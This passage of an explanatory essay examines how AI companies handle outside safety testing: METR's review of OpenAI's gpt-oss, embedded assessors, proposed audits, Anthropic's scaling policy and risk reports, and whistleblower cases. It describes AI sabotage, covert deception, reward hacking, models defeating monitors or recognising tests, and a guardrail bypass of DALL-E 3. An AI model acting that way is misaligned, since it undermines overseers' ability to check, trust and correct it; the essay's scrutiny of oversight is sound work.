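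The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI had run this sort of test only on older models. OpenAI's researchers did the fine-tuning themselves and asked outsiders to review the method. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explained that few organisations outside the major AI companies had the infrastructure and expertise to repeat the work. That is a reasonable argument for a review, but the reviewers still depended on OpenAI's experiments.

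METR, one of the reviewers, described the scope as "intentionally narrow". It received an early draft of OpenAI's research paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on a different model, o4-mini. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that:

- improved the methods for drawing out dangerous abilities, or added tests
- concerned catastrophic risk
- needed no more than 14 business days and used data OpenAI could obtain

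METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model's weights. The 14-day limit also ruled out one of the most important recommendations a reviewer might make, which is to run an experiment that takes longer, such as two months.

METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and later judged how many OpenAI had carried out:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Carried out | Urgent ones carried out |
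|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | None made |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 5 of 6 |

OpenAI counted nine as adopted. The difference is probably the sixth urgent recommendation, which METR considered only partly addressed.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in the instructions for biology experiments. It was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not already beaten experts, so a flaw in it could have changed OpenAI's conclusion about whether a model was dangerous. OpenAI fixed problems that had inflated the scores and reran all the models. It also trained gpt-oss on protocols containing deliberate errors, to bring the experiment closer to what a determined attacker might achieve. At METR's request,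 it published results that helped readers tell whether a model couldn't answer or refused to.

OpenAI gave METR reasons for the recommendations it declined. METR counted four that called for additional tests it had not considered urgent. The suggested safeguard had a procedural problem, because OpenAI had included safeguards in an earlier version of the review guidelines but dropped them from the later one.

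The most important disagreement was over the threshold for deciding that a model had reached High. METR asked for clear criteria, such as which experts the model had to outperform. OpenAI answered that it used "a holistic process" that considered test results, possible attacks, available safeguards and other evidence. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds set before the tests. It would not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them.

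Companies have reasons to use judgement, since a single score can mislead and a test can be faulty. But someone who does not know the threshold cannot tell by how much a model missed it, or whether the company changed it after seeing the result. METR could improve OpenAI's experiments but not check the conclusion OpenAI drew from them.

OpenAI also had METR remove a passage from its account of the review. In the passage, METR discussed OpenAI's response on the thresholds and compared the published research paper with the earlier draft, which OpenAI considered confidential. METR disclosed the removal and said it had not changed METR's conclusions, but readers lost a way to see how OpenAI's explanation had developed on a point still in dispute.

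METR's recommendations reached both the researchers and the Safety Advisory Group, which could use them in advising OpenAI's leadership. Neither METR nor OpenAI mentions any resulting delay to the release.

### Permission to publish

METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, as it did again for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. In November 2025, OpenAI released excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. These terms require testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research, and they make the output of any model OpenAI has not yet released to the public confidential.

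A tester who finds a danger before a launch therefore needs OpenAI's permission to tell the public while publicity might still delay the launch. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and the METR reports show that it will approve unflattering ones. Secrecy can also be justified if a report would teach readers how to misuse a model. But the contract excerpts do not limit OpenAI to those grounds for refusing permission.

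OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or with free use of its models, though some decline. The company says payment never depends on the result, which removes the most direct conflict of interest. But an assessor who hopes for another contract may still be reluctant to raise problems.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Sam Altman made OpenAI's promise on 12 September 2026. Later that month, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which included time for the company to fix problems before the findings came out (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, it named the first four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

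| Organisation | What it will examine | Time and results |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
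| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, meaning exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

The access goes well beyond ordinary pre-release testing. Depending on the assessment, OpenAI provides checkpoints, source code, training data and records from its monitoring systems. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also lists raw reasoning, safety case documents and at least one model otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff. Transluce still described this access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

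Conversations with employees are more restricted. Apollo may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reported. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen these relationships as standards for such work developed.

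These rules make an outside assessor much less useful to an employee who thinks a model needs more testing. The employee cannot raise the matter with Apollo privately. Employees may also be reluctant to try, because OpenAI had fired three safety researchers weeks earlier in a case involving an outside evaluation organisation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined, according to Apollo's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also gives the company early notice of what its employees have been saying.

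OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce controls its own report, subject to similar redactions, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI has kept for internal use, however serious those results are. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and finally to the committee. If that fails, it can go to the committee directly. Google's reviewers of Bard do not seem to have had a comparable way to bypass their manager.

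Transluce is not taking payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI's rules for the programme cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", usually a wait before someone moves between the company and an assessor. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work.

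### Who can use a finding to delay a release

OpenAI chose all four organisations, and Transluce can send only people OpenAI approves. OpenAI can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These reasons are legitimate, but the company still has a say over who examines it.

Transluce's published terms include no rule for ending the pilot early. In practice, OpenAI could end it by withdrawing access, since the work depends on OpenAI's models, equipment and offices. Transluce could complain to the board committee, but it could not finish the assessment without access. Transluce also expects a fuller second round in early 2027, which gives it some reason to avoid a break with OpenAI.

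None of the assessors has a published right to delay a release. OpenAI designed the first assessments around models in training and internal use, and has not tied them to the launch of a particular model. It published the system card for GPT-6.2 the day after announcing the programme, before Transluce's team had started work. OpenAI's leadership or the board committee could still stop a later release if a finding persuaded them to.

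Informal influence can be enough when a problem is easy to demonstrate and fix, as when SecureBio's findings led OpenAI to update GPT-6.2 Astra before release. But before the pilot, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings had little influence on decisions. In December, EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits on Apollo's access might prevent it from reaching a definite conclusion. If that happens, OpenAI will have to decide whether an inconclusive assessment is a reason to wait.

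### What an audit would add

The four organisations are assessing questions they agreed with OpenAI, whereas an auditor would check the company more broadly against an outside standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed such audits in January. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, and his co-authors included staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These staff would benefit from a larger market for outside assessment, but they also know the current weaknesses of such assessment first-hand.

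One proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's claims and examine the whole organisation.

Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all developers of the most capable AI. They want the leading companies to soon reach Level 2, where auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything significant.

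OpenAI's embedded assessments seem to fall between the first two levels. The assessors see far more than ordinary testers, but each examines a limited question, and Apollo depends on OpenAI to confirm what employees tell it. METR has also tried a broader approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of tying it to releases, so the time it has need not depend on a launch date. METR still needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public information.

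A full audit would use internal records and staff interviews to examine how a company makes safety decisions. That matters for disputes like those at Google and OpenAI, where the model's test scores were only part of the problem. An auditor could have compared the two versions of the Bard assessment, or asked OpenAI's lawyers whether GPT-4 Turbo really could skip the safety board.

Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from a company they audit. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Because an audit can go out of date within days, Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and new releases to trigger fresh reviews.

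Even this ambitious proposal does not recommend giving auditors a veto as a next step. It relies on others, such as directors, regulators, insurers and government buyers, to act on the auditors' findings. This division makes some sense, because an auditor who could block a product would become partly responsible for running the company. But it also means that a company might still release a model after an audit found its testing inadequate.

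### The auditors due by 31 December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to outside audits when they signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the accord called for "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether they worked, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Microsoft, OpenAI's partner on the joint safety board, is not one of the signatories.

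The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By the end of the month, each is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported.

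The companies must therefore hire their auditors at least a month before the deadline for the standards they will be audited against. Starting early could help if the auditors can question weak standards before the companies adopt them. But the companies choose both the auditors and the standards, which is close to the arrangement Brundage and colleagues wanted to avoid.

The controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment and ensure that the models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They respond directly to the break-ins of 2026, but would not necessarily cover a tester's complaint about a short window or the psychological harms that worried OpenAI's well-being council. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as partly meeting its commitments under the accord, so the same restrictions on access could carry over into its audit.

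Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could hire its auditor on time and still release its next model before the auditor had reported anything.

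## Anthropic's rules for deciding under uncertainty

Outside testers and auditors often can't tell a company clearly whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic has had written rules for that situation since 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The best-known use of those rules came in May 2025, when Anthropic could not show that its new model, Claude Opus 4, was safe to release with ordinary safeguards. It released the model with stronger ones without first settling whether they were necessary.

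Outsiders learn about Anthropic's decisions mostly from its own documents and from reviews it could redact. These sources explain the company's reasoning well, but they rarely show which employees disagreed or how strongly.

### Who writes the assessment and who decides

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its released models and on any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets out the procedure:

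1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. The company asks staff for comments, especially on weak methods and missing evidence. It usually consults trusted outsiders too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any release or further development can go ahead.
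4. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Passing on the comments guards against what happened to Google's Bard assessment, where senior leaders may never have seen the reviewers' recommendation. The protection is incomplete because the policy does not specify which employees must comment or whether senior leaders must receive the comments unedited. The policy also has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

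The directors normally hear of a decision after the two executives have made it. The one exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable.

Anthropic may release a new model before the next Risk Report. But if the model is significantly more capable than any whose risks the company has already analysed in public, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis.

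### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Its main power is to choose directors. In 2023, Anthropic expected the trustees to elect a majority of the board within four years.

The trustees also receive regular briefings on model training, test results and safeguards. Since April 2026, they have been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. The board must consult them before it changes the policy.

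None of this lets the trustees block an ordinary release. They could use their influence over the board to change who runs the company, but probably not in time to stop an imminent launch. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so sceptics doubt that the Trust would restrain Anthropic in a serious conflict.

### How staff can report a breach

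Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, employees must be able to send it to a director. Anthropic promises to investigate, keep a record and protect the employee from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate.

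AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, analysed an earlier version of the detailed procedure. Anthropic took anonymous reports through NAVEX, an outside company's software, and the channel also seemed open to research partners and evaluation organisations. A March update (Anthropic, 2026) added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

The channel covers only breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks the chief executive followed every step but still made a reckless decision can't use it. That person can comment on the Risk Report, if they can see enough of it. Anthropic used to share the full text with all staff who had regular security clearance. Since July 2026, it has promised the unredacted version to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest. It cited its growth and the sensitivity of some evidence. Fewer people can now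 notice when a conclusion depends on weak evidence.

### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The commitment applied whatever other companies did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced it with two lists. One describes what Anthropic plans to do by itself. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

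In return, Anthropic introduced the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals against which the company grades its progress. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid.

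Critics objected that a promise to stop matters most when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, and that Anthropic had withdrawn its promise as that point approached. Defenders correctly replied that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. But under the old policy, Anthropic could not go ahead with inadequate safeguards without first breaking or rewriting its promise in public, which would harm the company.

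Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, in which case Anthropic will match their precautions before proceeding. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor, which may be the most dangerous situation. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, but did not commit to doing so.

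The rules on outside review have a similar gap. Anthropic must obtain a review only if the trustees request one, or if a model is "highly capable" and the public version of the report omits important evidence. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes "highly capable" as a very high bar. Anthropic has voluntarily commissioned reviews for models that fall below it.

### Claude Opus 4: stronger safeguards without a finding

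Anthropic's older rules were still in force when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. To release a model with ordinary safeguards, the company had to make an affirmative case that the model was sufficiently far from each capability threshold. With GPT-4o, by contrast, the launch date was already set, and testers had to look for a reason to stop the release.

The threshold concerned a model's ability to help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial described in Claude Opus 4's system card, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, but for the first time it could not rule that out.

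Anthropic therefore applied AI Safety Level 3, its name for a stronger set of protections. These included classifiers, separate AI filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic also tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without the extra protections, because it could still make the case that this model was safe without them.

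This was a sensible way to handle an unclear result. More trials might have taken months and still left room for disagreement. An unnecessary filter would also do fairly little harm, mainly inconveniencing biologists and chemists with legitimate questions.

But the rule shifted attention to Level 3's requirements, which Anthropic had just changed. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its Level 3 security had to withstand. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the model. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the standard shortly before it had to meet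 it.

### Asking staff whether the model could replace them

Anthropic had another threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. By February 2026, most of the automated tests for this were no longer useful for its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to the model's system card. In the final count, none believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on supporting tools.

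Some had initially given answers that suggested otherwise, but none did after Anthropic asked them to clarify what they meant. For Claude Mythos Preview in April, it asked 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on tools. Anthropic did not follow up this time, but it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers, as it had for the previous model.

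Follow-up questions can correct misunderstandings, since "replace a researcher" is vague. But if a company questions only the people who gave the alarming answer, it corrects mistakes in one direction and misses anyone who said no because they misread the question. Employees asked to reconsider may also guess what their employer hopes to hear. Anthropic could have avoided both problems by interviewing everyone, or by having an outsider conduct the interviews without knowing who had given which answer.

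The sample is also small. Even taken at face value, a result of 0 out of 16 is compatible with up to 17% of similar employees disagreeing, by the same calculation used earlier for the failed intrusion attempts. Employees can also all agree and still be wrong about a model. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

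In a note dated 10 February, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It maintained that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but it also published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised when it released the previous model. The old policy would have required a similar argument if the model had crossed the threshold.

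Two weeks later, version 3.0 took effect. The current threshold for automated research is much higher. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of progress. This makes it easier to defend a judgment that a model hasn't crossed the threshold, but Anthropic now has to analyse the risk of sabotage in its Risk Reports either way.

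### METR's reviews

Sabotage here means a model secretly undermining the work of the people using it, for instance by manipulating its successors' training or the evidence that they are safe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's models that summer to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Two other Anthropic employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote an internal review, which the company published with the report.

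METR, an outside organization, examined the same report in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and agreed with the conclusion. Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, answered written questions and let the reviewers interview employees. METR also learned how much computing power Anthropic had added between models, which mattered because part of the report's argument was that the new models did not differ greatly from older ones, a claim the public could not check.

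The questions were useful to Anthropic too. In one case, they revealed a misunderstanding among its staff about whether its training methods might make the model's written reasoning harder to monitor.

METR's main doubt was about later models. Anthropic's argument relied on tests and monitoring that a more capable model might learn to defeat, and METR had not seen a rigorous plan from any company for dealing with that. METR also had to accept many of Anthropic's statements in good faith, and said its review would not have held up against a company trying to deceive it. Because METR was criticising an argument Anthropic had written, it could easily have missed dangers Anthropic had not considered.

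METR published a similar review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, after the model was already available and too late to affect its release. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence clearly presented on the whole but wanted more analysis in places. The criticism led Anthropic to improve the argument in a revised report, which METR also reviewed.

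METR was less satisfied with Anthropic's first full Risk Report's claims about automated research, and found in a review published in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It doubted that employees' survey answers were well calibrated, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before replacing researchers altogether.

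The terms of these reviews varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal text when they examined the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access like an employee's. This access led to a sharper disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

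Readers cannot easily judge who was right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could state its overall conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Its better access reduced how much it had to trust Anthropic, but left the public relying more on METR's word.

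### Releasing Mythos to some users

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that would use the model's hacking ability to find and fix flaws in important software. The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction because it has no threshold for cyberattacks. In a later announcement, Anthropic wrote that models of this class had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks".

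Anthropic then offered similar abilities more widely by selling one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. A tester who thinks a model is too dangerous for the public can therefore argue for releasing it to a narrower group instead of not releasing it. This works only if Anthropic vets its customers well and Fable's safeguards prevent misuse by the public.

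Biology has been the hardest area to judge. Anthropic accepts that these models have reached the lower of its two thresholds, which concerns help with known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need.

Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" in its system card. It also thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold "with some uncertainty" and kept the previous version's biological safeguards for the public model.

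In November, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which people worked with the model for 16 hours on one of two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. The scenarios were presumably stand-ins for weapons research.

| Measure | Result |
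|---|---|
| Bacteriophage participants who said they could not have finished in time without the model | 13 of 16 |
| Rare-earth participants who said the same | 14 of 16 |
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Highest score that any report has received for feasibility | 3 out of 10 |

The first three results suggest that the model saves experts a great deal of time. The last is the best evidence that it cannot replace them, because the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only superficially relevant.

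Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed that Mythos 5.2 was probably below the threshold, but he doubted the method. Each model scores somewhat higher than the last, and Anthropic then decides whether the increase is enough to cross the threshold, without making clear what score would be. He expected that someone would eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back, and was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

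A model could keep scoring 3 for feasibility because of poor judgement, and better tools or a more skilled team could then make up for it. This is a good objection to relying on the score. A longer exercise with better tools might show the change earlier.

### The argument over research speed

Mowshowitz disagreed more strongly with Anthropic about automated research, where he thought the company should have treated the threshold as crossed. He cited METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three.

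Much of this dispute comes from how Anthropic defines its threshold, which requires the overall pace of AI progress to double. In the company's example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and better methods make training three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

Suppose AI doubles the pace at which researchers improve their methods, but computing power grows as before. The combined gain is 9 × 3 = 27 times. Since 27 is 9 raised to the power 1.5, overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast as normal. Research can therefore speed up a lot without crossing the threshold.

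In July 2026, Anthropic also clarified that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI was only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, because the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing, accelerating progress. That aim is coherent, but Anthropic would have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

METR's test of Mythos 5.2 before its release was also inconclusive. METR (2026) worked mainly through the interface that customers use, with some information from Anthropic. It thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. It made these observations on 23 September, before finishing its longer study inside Anthropic.

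### Does assuming the worst end the argument?

Suppose two reviewers disagree about a new model. One thinks there is a 10% chance that it could give an attacker decisive help with a weapon, and the other thinks 60%. The company will accept at most a 1% chance that a determined attacker gets that help. To find the remaining risk, multiply each reviewer's estimate by the chance that the safeguards fail. These figures are invented:

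| Chance that the safeguards fail | Remaining risk, first reviewer | Remaining risk, second reviewer | Remaining risk if the model is certainly dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 30% | 50% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 3% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1% |

Both reviewers oppose the release with the weakest safeguards and can accept it with the strongest, even if they still disagree about the model. In the middle row, they disagree about whether to release it. Adding safeguards because the model might be dangerous therefore ends the dispute only if those safeguards would be good enough for a model that was certainly dangerous.

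This is an improvement for biological misuse, because people can attack a filter and count how often they get through, which is easier than measuring whether a model could replace a world-leading scientist. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, so some of its evidence comes from people who gain by proving it wrong. But it acknowledges that it cannot guarantee results against attackers who keep adapting, and a reviewer could reasonably ask for longer testing of the safeguards before accepting a 1% failure rate.

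Anthropic's own commitments also limit the effect of this assumption. If the company treated a model as having crossed CB-2, it would have to extend protections at least as strong as Level 3 to more uses and propose ways for governments to detect the most worrying threats. Its recommendations for the industry go further and would probably require security against well-resourced attackers trying to steal the model, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

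Sabotage is harder, because judging the safeguards depends on some of the same evidence as judging the model. Anthropic can monitor a model's work and require people to review its code, but it has to test whether a deceptive model would get past these checks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. Either would make both the model and the safeguards look better than they are.

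There may be no comparable safeguard for automated research. Filters on customers' requests do little if the danger is that Anthropic's own research is moving too fast for people to check. Anthropic plans to improve its security and log more of its internal work. Slowing the research would address the danger more directly, but the company no longer promises to do that while a careless competitor is close behind.

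## Complaints taken outside the company and the law that now covers them

An employee who loses an argument about a model's safety can take it to a regulator, a legislator or the public. Until recently, no American law specifically covered AI company employees who did this. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. It also requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety rules they publish. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it.

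### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, began testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in November 2023. The tool used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model and was already open to the public. Jones did not work on it, but he told CNBC that he was one of many employees and outsiders who tested Microsoft's AI in their spare time.

Jones, a Microsoft employee, first reported a way round DALL-E 3's guardrails, then concentrated on harmful images that users had not asked for. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a sexually objectified woman. According to ABC17 News' *Microsoft employee*, Jones also criticised Microsoft for marketing the tool as safe, including for children. He wanted the company to withdraw it until it had better safeguards.

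| Where Jones took his complaint | What happened |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, from late 2023 | Microsoft advised him to take his findings to OpenAI |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Jones told CNBC he got no reply; OpenAI later said it had investigated and that his technique did not bypass its safety systems |
| Open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, December 2023 | Microsoft's legal department demanded, through a manager, that he delete it, and he did |
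| Members of Congress and Washington's state attorney general, early 2024 | Senate staff met him; no public action is known |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC), 6 March 2024 | The FTC confirmed it had received his letter but did not comment further |
| Microsoft's board, 6 March 2024 | Microsoft said it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels" |

SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Jones had already taken his findings to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and to executives in charge of the image generator, although Microsoft's last answer implies that he had bypassed the proper route.

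The referral to OpenAI made sense for a flaw in DALL-E 3, but less sense for the harmful images. Jones told O'Brien that ChatGPT used the same model without producing the same harmful results, because OpenAI had added different safeguards. If he was right, Microsoft could have fixed many of the problems by changing the safeguards in its own product.

CNBC repeated some of Jones's tests and got similar images, so the complaint does not depend on his word alone. The examples do not show how often ordinary users saw such images. Two days after he wrote to the FTC, CNBC reported that Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts he had criticised and added a warning about repeated violations. The prompt "car accident" still produced disturbing pictures, and Microsoft kept the tool available. Jones had already been complaining for three months, so the press coverage probably did more than his internal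 reports to bring about the changes.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Jones kept his job and could speak to journalists, but many people leaving OpenAI believed they could not. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Employees who refused risked losing vested equity (shares they had already earned).

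The vested equity that employees risked by refusing to sign could be most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later described the Bing test in India, refused even though he expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million. Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed by the terms and had not known about them, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. The signature does not prove that he knew about the terms, because he could have signed without reading every clause.

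Within days of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the ban on criticizing the company. It kept the ban for those it had promised not to criticize in return.

Some of those who left OpenAI before May 2024 without criticising its testing may therefore have kept quiet because they had signed.

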